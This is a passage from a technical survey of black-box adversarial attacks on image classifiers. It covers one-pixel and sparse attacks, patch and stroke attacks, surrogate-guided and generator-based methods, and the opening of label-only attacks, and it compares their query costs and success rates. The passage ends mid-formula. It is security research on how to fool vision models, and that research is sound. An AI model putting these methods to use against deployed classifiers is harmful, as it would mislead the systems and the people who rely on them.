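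| Pixels changed | Colours per pixel | Choices of position | Choices of colour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 |
| 1 of 1,024 | 16.8 million | 1,024 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 of 1,024 | 8 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10³² |
| 50 of 50,176 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 4.8 × 10²¹⁵ |

Restricting the colours to the extremes makes the one-pixel space two million times smaller. If the loss is linear, this does not weaken the best possible attack, because the vertex argument applies to the range from 0 to 1 just as it does to the range from −epsilon to +epsilon. With ten pixels or more, most of the remaining choices are about position, and the attacks below differ mainly in how they find good positions.

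### Local search and differential evolution

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began with a test in which position hardly mattered. They gave one random pixel a value far outside the valid range, and on CIFAR-10 almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label. With valid values, single pixels are much weaker, so they added a search for the best positions:

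1. The attack picks 10% of the pixels at random, which is about 5,000 in a 224-by-224 image.
2. It changes each of them strongly, one at a time, and records the probability of the true class. This takes one query per pixel.
3. It keeps the five pixels that lowered the probability most and multiplies their values by 1.5. A value that leaves the valid range wraps round to the other end.
4. If the label hasn't changed, the next candidates are the pixels in small squares around those five, and the attack returns to the second step.

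The attack runs for at most 150 rounds, so it changes at most 750 pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan shrink the search by assuming that good positions lie close together. But they allow up to 500 queries in each later round, so a full run on a large image could take almost 80,000 queries. They report running times instead of query counts. The second step may also use test values outside the valid range, which an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files couldn't send.

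On CIFAR-10, the attack raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% by changing 38 pixels on average. On ImageNet, it raised a small VGG network's error rate from 58.27% to 93.59% by changing about 216 pixels, so it succeeded on about 85% of the images the network had classified correctly. On the deeper VGG-19, it succeeded on about 48% of such images. These networks date from 2014 or earlier.

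Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed only one pixel. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, and the attack improves a whole population of candidates by differential evolution. To make a new candidate v, it combines three existing ones,

$$v = a + F\,(b - c),$$

where F sets the size of the step. With F = 0.5 and candidates in columns 10, 20 and 12, the new one goes to column 14. The new candidate replaces an old one if it does better. As the population gathers around good solutions, the differences between candidates shrink, and so do the steps.

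The one-pixel attack succeeded on about 68% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16% of ImageNet test images. Each new candidate takes one query, so evolving a population of 400 for 100 generations takes 40,400 queries, including those for the initial population. Trying every one-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image would take 8,192 queries, about a fifth as many, if the attacker used only the eight colours with each channel at its minimum or maximum.

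### Sparse-RS

Trying every pixel in every extreme colour doesn't scale to ImageNet. An earlier attack, CornerSearch, starts that way, and on a 224-by-224 image the first phase alone takes 401,408 queries. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, replaced it with random search. Their attack changes exactly k pixels at all times:

1. It picks k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour.
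2. It restores some of these pixels to their original colours and picks the same number of new ones elsewhere.
3. It gives the new pixels random extreme colours and leaves the other changed pixels alone.
4. It submits the image and keeps the swap if the margin loss has fallen.
5. It repeats the last three steps, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the budget runs down.

The attack samples positions first and colours second, and a single query tests both. It has no step for recolouring a pixel, so if a good position gets a bad colour, the attack can correct it only by dropping the pixel and later picking it again by chance.

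Croce and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images, allowing changes to at most 50 pixels, or 0.1%, of each image. The reported percentages are error rates after the attack, so they include images the network misclassified from the start.

| Attack | Information | Query limit | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | Scores | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
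| PGD adapted to the l0 limit | Scores, estimated gradient | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| PGD adapted to the l0 limit | Whole model | none | 87.0% | 81.2% |

With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that VGG-16-BN had classified correctly, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

An attack without gradients beats one with gradients here, more likely because the white-box attack is weak than because of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as strong evidence of masking, but these networks were trained normally. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a sparse attack moves a pixel all the way to an extreme colour. Croce and colleagues also note that the set of images with at most k changed pixels is discrete, which makes it poorly suited to gradient methods.

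### How good do the positions have to be?

Croce and colleagues analyse the search for a linear loss in which each of the d inputs has only one possible change. Call an input good if its change is among the m that lower the loss most. The attack swaps one input at a time. When i of its k inputs are good, a swap adds another good one if it drops one of the k − i bad inputs and picks one of the m − i good inputs not yet in the set. The expected number of queries until all k are good is therefore

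$$\mathbb{E}[t_k] = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(d-k)\,k}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

For k = 50 and d = 50,176, one input per pixel, the formula gives:

| The attack's 50 pixels are all among | Expected queries |
| --- | --- |
| the best 10% (5,018 pixels) | about 2,300 |
| the best 1% (502 pixels) | about 24,400 |
| the best 50 | about 4.1 million |

An attacker who measured every pixel separately would need 50,177 queries to find the best 50. Random search needs far fewer queries if pixels from the best 10% are sufficient, but far more if the attack requires the very best ones. The results on ImageNet suggest that fairly good positions are usually enough. But the formula ignores colour, and the effect of one pixel on a real network depends on the others.

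### Choosing the colours in advance

*BruSLeAttack* (BruSLe; Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) starts by drawing an image of random colours, then searches only over which of its pixels to copy. For ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, removing colour from the search reduces the number of candidates from 3.6 × 10³² to 3.3 × 10²³. BruSLe uses a Bayesian method to learn from the classifier's earlier outputs which positions are worth changing, whereas Sparse-RS picks new positions at random.

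The drawback is that each pixel can only take the one colour randomly assigned to it. If each colour channel is randomly set to its minimum or maximum, there are eight possible colours, and about one pixel in eight is assigned the best one. In a 224-by-224 image, that gives an attack about 6,270 well-coloured pixels from which to choose the 50 it changes, so the restriction should do little harm. In a CIFAR-10 image, it gives an attack about 128 from which to choose ten.

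Vo and colleagues report that BruSLe outperforms Sparse-RS on ImageNet within 10,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which tests a defence, still calls BruSLe the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks. That paper lets BruSLe alter 100 or 300 pixels on ImageNet, while others allow 50 or 150, so success rates from different papers seldom apply to the same pixel limit.

### BruSLe and GreedyPixel without an epsilon limit

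Wang and colleagues also ran GreedyPixel with no limit on epsilon. The attack tries eight colours at one pixel after another. Without the limit, adding or subtracting epsilon and then clipping sets each colour channel to 1 or 0, so the candidates are the eight extreme colours. The researchers compared GreedyPixel with BruSLe on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 20,000 queries per image. The last column gives GreedyPixel's average query count divided by eight.

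| Target | BruSLe: pixels | BruSLe: success | BruSLe: mean queries | GreedyPixel: success | GreedyPixel: mean queries | GreedyPixel: pixels visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 98.7% | 367 | 100.0% | 318 | about 40 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.0% | 913 | 99.9% | 980 | about 122 |
| ViT-Base | 50 | 98.6% | 1,509 | 100.0% | 1,620 | about 202 |
| VGG19-BN | 50 | 99.3% | 391 | 99.9% | 477 | about 60 |

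GreedyPixel succeeds slightly more often than BruSLe, but the two attacks didn't have the same pixel limit. On ResNet-50, BruSLe was limited to 50 pixels, while GreedyPixel could visit about 122 with 980 queries. GreedyPixel may have left some of those unchanged, since it rejects colours that don't lower the loss, but Wang and colleagues note in a comparison of sample images that BruSLe changed fewer pixels. We therefore can't tell from this test which attack is better at a given number of pixels.

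BruSLe's successful attacks may also have taken fewer queries than its averages suggest. If those averages include each failure as 20,000 queries, as GreedyPixel's ImageNet averages appear to, the 2% of attacks that failed on ResNet-50 account for 400 of BruSLe's average of 913 queries. Successful attacks would then have averaged about 520 queries for BruSLe and 960 for GreedyPixel.

GreedyPixel's changes were harder to see than BruSLe's, even though GreedyPixel altered more pixels. In a study with 30 participants, 20 of GreedyPixel's 50 ImageNet examples passed as unaltered, compared with 2 of BruSLe's 50. The surrogate's ranking tends to steer GreedyPixel towards edges and textures, where changes attract less attention.

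The mismatch is greatest against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where Wang and colleagues let each attack make all 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on 84.6%, 82.7% and 93.2% of images, and BruSLe on 72.5%, 75.5% and 57.1%. BruSLe could still change only ten pixels, while GreedyPixel had enough queries to try all eight colours at every pixel twice, so nothing limited its perturbation. Its search space contained almost every picture that can be drawn in eight colours, which must include images of other classes, so when GreedyPixel failed, the greedy search had got stuck.

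### A single patch

Some attacks confine the changes to one region, as a sticker would. Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for patches, searches for a square patch's position and the colour of each of its pixels. It starts by filling the patch with random squares in extreme colours. Each query then tests either moving the patch slightly or adding a new square of colour inside it. Both the moves and the squares shrink over time, and towards the end the attack changes one colour channel at a time.

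With a 20-by-20 patch and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of ImageNet images against a VGG network and 79.5% against a ResNet. Including failures, it used an average of 2,160 and 2,808 queries, with medians of 429 and 438. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues allowed a 40-by-40 patch and 50,000 queries, and Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6% of images. A white-box patch attack reached 99.4% and 94.8%, so gradients do help when the altered pixels form a patch.

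A 20-by-20 patch covers 400 pixels, eight times as many as the 50 scattered pixels that raised the error rate above 95% on similar networks. It also allows more possible perturbations, about 10³⁶⁶ with extreme colours, compared with 10²¹⁶ for the scattered pixels. Yet it succeeds less often, because it can go in only 42,025 positions and most of its pixels are included whether or not they help. An l-infinity limit doesn't restrict how many pixels a square can change, but here each changed pixel counts against the limit.

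One patch can also work on many images. Croce and colleagues optimised 50-by-50-pixel patches on batches of 30 images, placing them at random positions and using 100,000 queries per patch. Patches from Patch-RS made the classifier assign the chosen class to 70.8% of images not used in the search. Patches built only on a surrogate model succeeded on at most 3.3%.

### Several patches or strokes

Two newer attacks divide the permitted area among several shapes. IMPACT, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses several irregular patches and optimises their outlines and contents together by evolutionary search. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, use something much simpler. A stroke is a filled rectangle of a single colour, described by

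$$s = (x_c,\, y_c,\, \theta,\, \ell,\, w,\, c),$$

which are its centre, angle, length, width and colour. In the main untargeted tests every stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide, so the attack searches only for the centre, the angle and the colour. That makes six numbers per stroke, and 21 strokes without overlap cover 1% or 2% of a 224-by-224 image. The whole perturbation then has 126 numbers. A single patch covering 2% of the image has about 3,000, three for each pixel.

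STROKE tries 25 random strokes, adds the best one, and repeats until the strokes cover enough of the image. It then removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements, and keeps a replacement only if it improves on the old stroke.

The table gives success rates on ImageNet after 5,000 and 10,000 queries, for regions covering nominally 1% and 2% of the image. STROKE counts rounds of candidates as queries.

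| Target | Attack | Untargeted, 1% | Untargeted, 2% | Targeted, 1% | Targeted, 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | STROKE | 90.0 / 92.8% | 96.8 / 98.4% | 20.2 / 31.8% | 27.2 / 43.0% |
| | IMPACT | 87.2 / 90.0% | 94.2 / 96.4% | 24.6 / 38.4% | 38.4 / 57.8% |
| | Patch-RS | 82.4 / 88.2% | 89.8 / 93.6% | 7.6 / 10.8% | 12.2 / 20.0% |
| VGG-16 | STROKE | 100.0 / 100.0% | 100.0 / 100.0% | 57.6 / 71.8% | 67.8 / 80.0% |
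| | IMPACT | 92.8 / 94.6% | 94.2 / 95.2% | 16.2 / 27.6% | 34.6 / 35.4% |
| | Patch-RS | 88.6 / 92.4% | 92.8 / 94.4% | 10.8 / 16.6% | 15.6 / 30.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | STROKE | 95.2 / 95.8% | 93.4 / 95.2% | 43.2 / 69.6% | 51.6 / 70.8% |
| | IMPACT | 85.6 / 88.4% | 92.8 / 95.0% | 18.4 / 30.6% | 30.2 / 48.2% |
| | Patch-RS | 80.2 / 86.2% | 87.4 / 91.8% | 6.2 / 9.2% | 10.6 / 17.8% |

STROKE leads in every untargeted test and in the targeted tests on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. In the targeted tests on ResNet-50, IMPACT beats STROKE at both areas and both query budgets, by almost 15 percentage points at 2% area and 10,000 queries. IMPACT also leads in the targeted test on CIFAR-100, with 90.1% to STROKE's 80.8%. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference. STROKE's large lead on the other two ImageNet networks would be hard to explain if targeted attacks needed more detailed shapes than plain strokes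 can make.

Some of the smaller gaps may mean little. The figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from the IMPACT paper, and when Gupta and colleagues reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 at 1%, it succeeded on 83.3% of images rather than the reported 88.2%. That difference is larger than STROKE's untargeted lead over IMPACT on the same network. In a matched rerun at 2%, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 796 queries, and IMPACT on 95.8% with 839. Computing time differed far more, at 0.22 seconds per image for STROKE and 22.53 for IMPACT.

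### An area limit that holds only on average

Patch-RS keeps the altered area of every image within the limit. STROKE uses the limit only to decide when to stop adding strokes, and it applies it to the average area covered across the whole batch. Suppose it attacks ten images at the 2% setting, and eight succeed when strokes cover 0.5% of each. Those eight gain no more strokes but still count towards the average, so strokes can cover 8% of each of the other two before the average reaches 2%.

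This probably affects the perfect score on VGG-16. At the 2% setting, the attack averaged 176 queries on that model, enough for about seven strokes, or 0.7% of the image. The average coverage would then have stayed well below 2%, and the attack could have kept adding strokes to the hardest images until it reached a separate cap on the number of strokes. The "1%" and "2%" in the table are therefore looser limits for STROKE than for Patch-RS.

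### Which parts of STROKE matter?

Without the second phase, STROKE's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 84.6% to 64.0% at the 1% setting and from 99.4% to 95.6% at 2%, using slightly shorter strokes. But the version without it stopped after adding its last stroke, while the full attack used the rest of its 10,000 queries, so part of the gain may come from the extra queries.

Using randomly coloured strokes instead of only white ones raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 95.2% to 98.4% and reduced the average number of queries from 1,125 to 796, even though random colours make the search space larger.

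It is less clear how shape affects the number of queries an attack needs. Gupta and colleagues report averages of 1,485 queries for 6-by-6 squares, 799 for 18-by-2 rectangles, and 742 for circles of about the same area as the squares. They conclude from the squares and rectangles that long, thin strokes work better than short, thick ones. But a small circle and a small square are nearly the same shape, so thickness can't explain why the squares did so badly.

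Adversarial training against small changes gave no protection against strokes. STROKE succeeded on every image against two ResNet-50 models trained this way, averaging 381 and 243 queries, fewer than it needed against the ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard, a defence designed for localised changes, limited STROKE's success rate to 55.2% and raised the average to 4,817 queries when combined with a network that processes only small parts of the image at a time.

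## How many queries does knowledge from other models save?

Sparse-RS and STROKE find good positions by trying random ones. An attacker who has a surrogate model can instead use its gradient to estimate the target's, which takes no queries to the target. The estimate is rarely good enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues ran three recent transfer attacks against an ImageNet ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 4/255, the success rates were between 8.0% and 19.5%.

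Most attackers therefore combine prior knowledge with queries. They can use this knowledge to decide which candidates to try first, to limit the search directions, or to train a network that either proposes whole perturbations or compresses the search space.

### Trying the important pixels first

GreedyPixel tries eight colours at each pixel in turn, in an order set by a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin loss, add up its absolute values over each pixel's three channels, and sort the pixels from the highest sum to the lowest. A pixel with gradient values 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.6 and comes before one with 0.5, 0 and 0. If the loss is linear, the best of the eight colours lowers it by exactly epsilon times this score, so a perfect surrogate would give the best possible order.

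They tested several orders on ImageNet against the ResNet-50, with the same epsilon and at most 20,000 queries per image.

| Source of the order | Success rate | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.6% | 13,563 |
| Swin | 59.2% | 13,242 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| The target's own gradient | 86.1% | 7,826 |

A black-box attacker can't compute the order given by the target's own gradient, but it shows how much a ranking could achieve. It raises the success rate by 31.2 percentage points over a random order, while the best surrogate raises it by 5.1, about one sixth as much. The surrogate closes nearly the same fraction of the gap in mean queries, saving only 7% over a random order. On CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on every image with every order, the mean was 2,220 queries with a random order, 1,997 with the best surrogate and 1,510 with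 the target's own gradient, so the surrogate closed almost a third of the gap.

Surrogates may help more than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates, partly to make the changes harder to see. Their ablation used random orders in place of ordinary surrogates, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary network would rank the pixels for another ordinary network.

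A fixed order limits the damage from a bad surrogate, because the attack eventually reaches every pixel if the budget allows. Wang and colleagues also tried recomputing the ranking after every 100 pixels and returning to the top of the new list. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate from 100% to 40.0% when the ranking came from a surrogate, but only to 97.4% when it came from the target's own gradient. The restarts kept the attack on pixels that the surrogate ranked highly, whether or not they mattered to the target.

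### Following another model's gradient

GreedyPixel ignores the direction of the surrogate's gradient, but that direction can also save queries. By the earlier cosine formula, an attacker needs about c²d random directions to produce an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c in d dimensions. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 1,500 random directions on a 224-by-224 colour image, or 31 on a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can compute it without querying the target, and needs only one or two queries to find out whether to follow it or go the opposite way.

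The Subspace Attack of Yan and colleagues draws its directions from several surrogates and keeps a running estimate of the target's gradient. Each round has four steps:

1. The attack picks a surrogate at random and computes its gradient u at the current image.
2. It makes two versions of the running estimate, one with a little of u added and one with a little subtracted. It takes a short test step along each, which costs two queries.
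3. It adds u to the estimate in proportion to the difference between the two results. If subtracting u worked better, u enters with a minus sign.
4. It moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the estimate, and clips the result.

If u is perpendicular to the target's gradient, the two results are nearly the same and the estimate hardly changes. This wastes two queries but doesn't misdirect the attack. The greater danger is that none of the surrogates' gradients has a useful component. To get more variety from the same surrogates, Yan and colleagues use dropout, which temporarily switches off a random share of a network's units. The share starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per round, up to 50%.

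One experiment varied the amount of surrogate training data in untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 wide residual network, with an epsilon of 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries. The surrogates were an AlexNet and four VGG networks, all older designs. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Training images for the surrogates | Dropout | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
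| No surrogates (Bandits) | – | 713 | 266 | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | none | 519 | 48 | 9.6% |
| 2,000 | up to 50% | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | none | 239 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | up to 50% | 212 | 22 | 0.3% |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | none | 59 | 12 | 1.4% |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | up to 50% | 111 | 14 | 0.2% |

Even surrogates trained on 2,000 images that the target had never seen cut the mean number of queries by almost half and the median by more than three quarters. Surrogates that share the target's training data help far more, reducing the mean from 519 queries to 59 without dropout. Dropout helps most when the surrogates are weak, and it adds queries when they are already good. The number of surrogates hardly matters, since a single VGG-19 trained on the 2,000 images gave a mean of 400 queries and a failure rate of 0.6%.

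For their ImageNet experiments, Yan and colleagues trained three ResNets on 75,000 images. Attacks on Inception-v3 that used these models took a mean of 462 queries and failed 1.1% of the time, compared with 887 queries and 4.2% for Bandits. The savings were less even in targeted attacks. On the CIFAR-10 wide residual network, the median number of queries fell from 1,510 to 690, but the mean fell only from 5,003 to 4,360, so the hardest images still took thousands of queries.

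### When the surrogate points the wrong way

An attacker can save even more queries by stepping straight along the surrogate's gradient, without estimating the target's. *Switching Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) does this with an attack called SWITCH, which takes a trial step along the surrogate's gradient and uses one query to check the loss. If the loss has moved the wrong way, SWITCH instead steps in the opposite direction or along the gradient of another randomly chosen surrogate, and it keeps this second step whether or not it helps.

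Ma and colleagues found that the surrogate's step failed in 40% to 41% of iterations when they ran the reversing version on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, under an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The share for a typical image is probably lower, because difficult images account for many more iterations than easy ones. Reversing a bad step would always work if the loss were linear, but the reversed step improved on the previous loss only 50% to 53% of the time, so the loss curves noticeably over the length of one step. Switching to another surrogate worked in 76% to 79% of cases.

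The table compares the two versions with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. All three had the same epsilon and a limit of 10,000 queries. The surrogate was a ResNet-101, and the second version could also use 15 other models.

| Attack | DenseNet-121: success | Mean / median queries | ResNeXt-101 (32×4d): success | Mean / median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWITCH, reversing | 86.8% | 322 / 20 | 75.5% | 611 / 37 |
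| SWITCH, another surrogate | 94.4% | 167 / 11 | 87.7% | 265 / 17 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 160 / 74 | 99.4% | 396 / 158 |

SWITCH uses far fewer queries than Square Attack on the images where it succeeds, but it fails more often because the surrogate's directions stop helping on some images and it has no other source of directions. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the better version of SWITCH averages about 1,460 queries on the ResNeXt-101, and Square Attack averages about 450. On a CIFAR-10 wide residual network, SWITCH averages about 190 by the same calculation and Square Attack about 410, because SWITCH's success rate there is 98.5%.

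Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, added a fallback for when surrogates' loss gradients fail. Their attack, GFCS, tests a fixed-length step along a surrogate's loss gradient, then the opposite step if the first doesn't help, and keeps a step only if it helps. When every available surrogate has failed at the current image, GFCS assigns random weights to a surrogate's class scores and uses the gradient of their weighted sum. These directions come from *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020). For an ImageNet classifier, they span at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, out of the 268,203 in an Inception-v3 input. The attack keeps drawing such directions until one helps, then goes back to the loss gradient.

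Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per target, using at most 10,000 queries per image. The single surrogate was a ResNet-152, and the set of four comprised a VGG-19, a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-v2.

| Target | Median queries, one surrogate | Success, one surrogate | Without the fallback, one surrogate | Without the fallback, four surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
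| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

Most successful attacks use the fallback rarely or never, but without it, attacks with a single surrogate fail on a quarter to more than half of the images. Adding surrogates also prevents some of these failures, especially when one of them is related to the target, as VGG-19 is to VGG-16. Inception-v3 has no close relative in either surrogate set and is the hardest of the three targets to attack.

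Lord and colleagues conclude that different networks learn very similar functions, but their single-digit medians also depend on a generous l2 limit. It allows every coordinate to change by about 0.032, or eight brightness steps. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is about 12.3, well over twice the limit of 5 in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues tested GFCS with a tighter limit and an adversarially trained surrogate, and its success rate against a ResNet-50 was only 42.2%. The test doesn't show which of the two changes made the attack so much weaker.

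### Learning a smaller search space

Tu and colleagues built an early attack of this kind. AutoZOOM, which searches a small image and enlarges each proposal, can do the enlarging with an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the list. The attacker trains the pair to reproduce ordinary images and then discards the encoder. If δ′ is a short list and D the decoder, the attack submits

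$$x + D(\delta')$$

and uses the target's answers to improve δ′. The training takes place once, on unlabelled images from outside the target's training set, and needs no queries.

Tu and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM with plain bilinear resizing, which needs no training, so comparing the two versions shows how much the trained autoencoder helps. In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, the autoencoder version needed an average of 13,525 queries for a first success, 5% fewer than the 14,229 needed with resizing. Both versions searched about 1% as many dimensions as the original image. The autoencoder version used at least 95% fewer queries than a search of the full space, so almost all of the saving on ImageNet came from reducing the number of dimensions.

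On CIFAR-10, learning the compression mattered more. At one setting, the autoencoder version averaged 259 queries to first success and the resizing version 624. The autoencoder's reported saving over searching the full space was 35% to 40%, which implies roughly 400 to 430 queries without compression, so plain resizing took more queries than no compression. But the autoencoder's first successes had larger perturbations. When Tu and colleagues counted the queries needed to bring the perturbation below a common size, the autoencoder version needed 991 and the resizing version 835. They recommend plain resizing for testing robustness because it is easier to set up.

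### Generators that propose perturbations

*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator called MCG on attacks, unlike a decoder trained on ordinary images, which learns nothing about them. MCG takes an image and a list of random numbers and returns a perturbation, so it can produce many different perturbations for one image.

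In MCG, Yin and colleagues treat each image as a separate task and train a generator on surrogate models so that a few more training steps adapt it to a new image. This training takes no target queries. During the attack, they adapt the generator using the target's responses and the results of a few earlier attacks. They also adjust the surrogate to closely match the target's responses to the same queries, then use it to update the generator. An ordinary query attack can then start from the generator's perturbation or sample from its distribution. In Wang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, MCG averaged 745 queries and GreedyPixel 1,997, with almost the same success rate.

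Attacks that use knowledge from other models perform much worse on unfamiliar targets. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested three such attacks on ImageNet classifiers with only 100 queries per image. CGAttack models a distribution of perturbations for each image. DifAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate adversarial features from visible content, then searches only the adversarial features.

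| Target | Type of network | MCG: success | MCG: mean queries per success | DifAttack: success | CGAttack: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.6% | 4 | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 49.4% | 30 | 17.2% | 22.2% |
| Vision Mamba | State-space | 32.1% | 29 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 26.6% | 35 | 25.4% | 16.3% |
| Swin | Transformer | 23.8% | 31 | 23.9% | 19.5% |
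| MambaVision | State-space | 20.9% | 35 | 17.2% | 13.4% |

MCG used four queries per success on the ResNet-50, so its early proposals must often have been enough to fool the model. On Swin it failed on three images out of four and had no advantage over DifAttack. The surrogates still seem to help a little on such targets, since AdvFlow, which starts from a pretrained generative model without surrogates, succeeded on only 4.1% of images against Swin. Song and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had little reason to tune these methods carefully. That could have worsened all the results but wouldn't easily explain why MCG does so much better on the ResNet-50 than on Swin.

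A learned space may also be no better than directions taken straight from a surrogate. *Diversity can be Transferred* reports that its random class-score directions, combined with a transfer attack, performed about as well as TREMBA, which learns a compressed space from surrogates.

### A policy learned from scratch

An attacker can also learn what to propose from the target alone. RIBA, the attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, trains a new proposal policy for each image, without a surrogate or pretraining. The policy is a mean and a spread for each coordinate, from which the attack draws a perturbation. A very small network, the critic, learns from the target's stored answers to predict how well a perturbation will do. After each query, the attack updates the critic 40 times and then uses its predictions to improve the policy 120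 times, without further queries.

On 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, with an epsilon of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries against a ResNet-18 and Square Attack averaged 147, and both succeeded on every image. On ImageNet, RIBA's median query count against ViT-B/16 was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its average was higher. RIBA also needs extra computation, about 17,000 updates for an average CIFAR-10 attack, and it starts over with each image. The earlier attacks RLAB and QTRL train an agent beforehand and then reuse it.

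### Do the savings only move the cost elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues object that generators need large labelled datasets and computationally intensive training, which the attacker has to repeat when the target or the task changes. A count of queries per attacked image omits all of this, and can also omit some queries to the target. In Lord and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, LeBA, which keeps updating its surrogate from the target's outputs, had a median of 8 queries, excluding those used in a training phase on 1,000 other images. GFCS had a median of 6 without such a phase. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks agents that control simulated robots from images, reports target queries during training separately from those during the attack.

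The usual reply is that the attacker trains once and attacks many images. If training takes T target queries and the attacker then attacks N images at q queries each, the cost per image is

$$\frac{T}{N} + q.$$

Training surrogates reduces the total number of queries once the number of images attacked, N, exceeds the number of training queries, T, divided by the queries saved per image. Yan and colleagues trained their surrogates on public labelled images, so T was zero. If the attacker instead had to obtain each label with one query to the target, and the surrogates worked equally well, training for CIFAR-10 would take 2,000 queries. The attack saves about 321 queries per image compared with Bandits, so it would make up for those queries after seven images. Training for ImageNet would take 75,000 queries, which the attack would make up for after about 177 images against Inception-v3.

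So for an attacker with many images, the reply is convincing as far as queries are concerned. An attacker who wants to change the label of a single ImageNet photograph would do better to attack it directly with a few hundred queries. The attacker also needs suitable images, which are easy to find for ImageNet's classes but may not be for a private medical or industrial classifier.

The reply also assumes that what the attacker learned carries over to the next target. Yin and colleagues designed MCG to adapt during the attack, so Wang and colleagues overstate the objection when they say that it needs retraining for each new target. But Song and colleagues' results suggest that 100 queries are often too few for MCG to adapt to a transformer. Methods that follow surrogate gradients and check them with queries seem to work better on unfamiliar networks, though the tests aren't directly comparable.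 Against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models, the Subspace Attack with ordinary surrogates used a mean of 607 queries, compared with 931 for Bandits, and its failure rate was slightly lower, at 2.6% compared with 3.2%.

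## What happens when the classifier returns only a label?

Most of the attacks described so far use the classifier's scores to check whether a change has helped. An attacker who receives only the top class can't do this. If raising one coordinate lowers the margin from 0.3000 to 0.2999, the scores show the improvement, but the label is still "cat". The attacker could raise and lower each coordinate slightly in turn without ever changing the label.

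Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS* that small changes to an image are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates images the classifier labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. Label-only attacks therefore query images near this boundary.

### Distance instead of scores

Many label-only attacks look for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. If F(x) is the label of image x and y its true class, the boundary distance along a direction d is

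$$R(d) = \inf\{\,r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \neq y\,\},$$

the smallest step along d that produces a wrong label. It is infinite if no step does. When every entry of d is +1 or −1, r is also the l-infinity size of the perturbation, so the attack succeeds once it finds a direction with R(d) ≤ ε.

This distance can take the place of the margin loss because it, too, can improve little by little. For a linear loss with slopes g_i,

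$$R(d) = \frac{L(x)}{-\sum_i g_i d_i}$$

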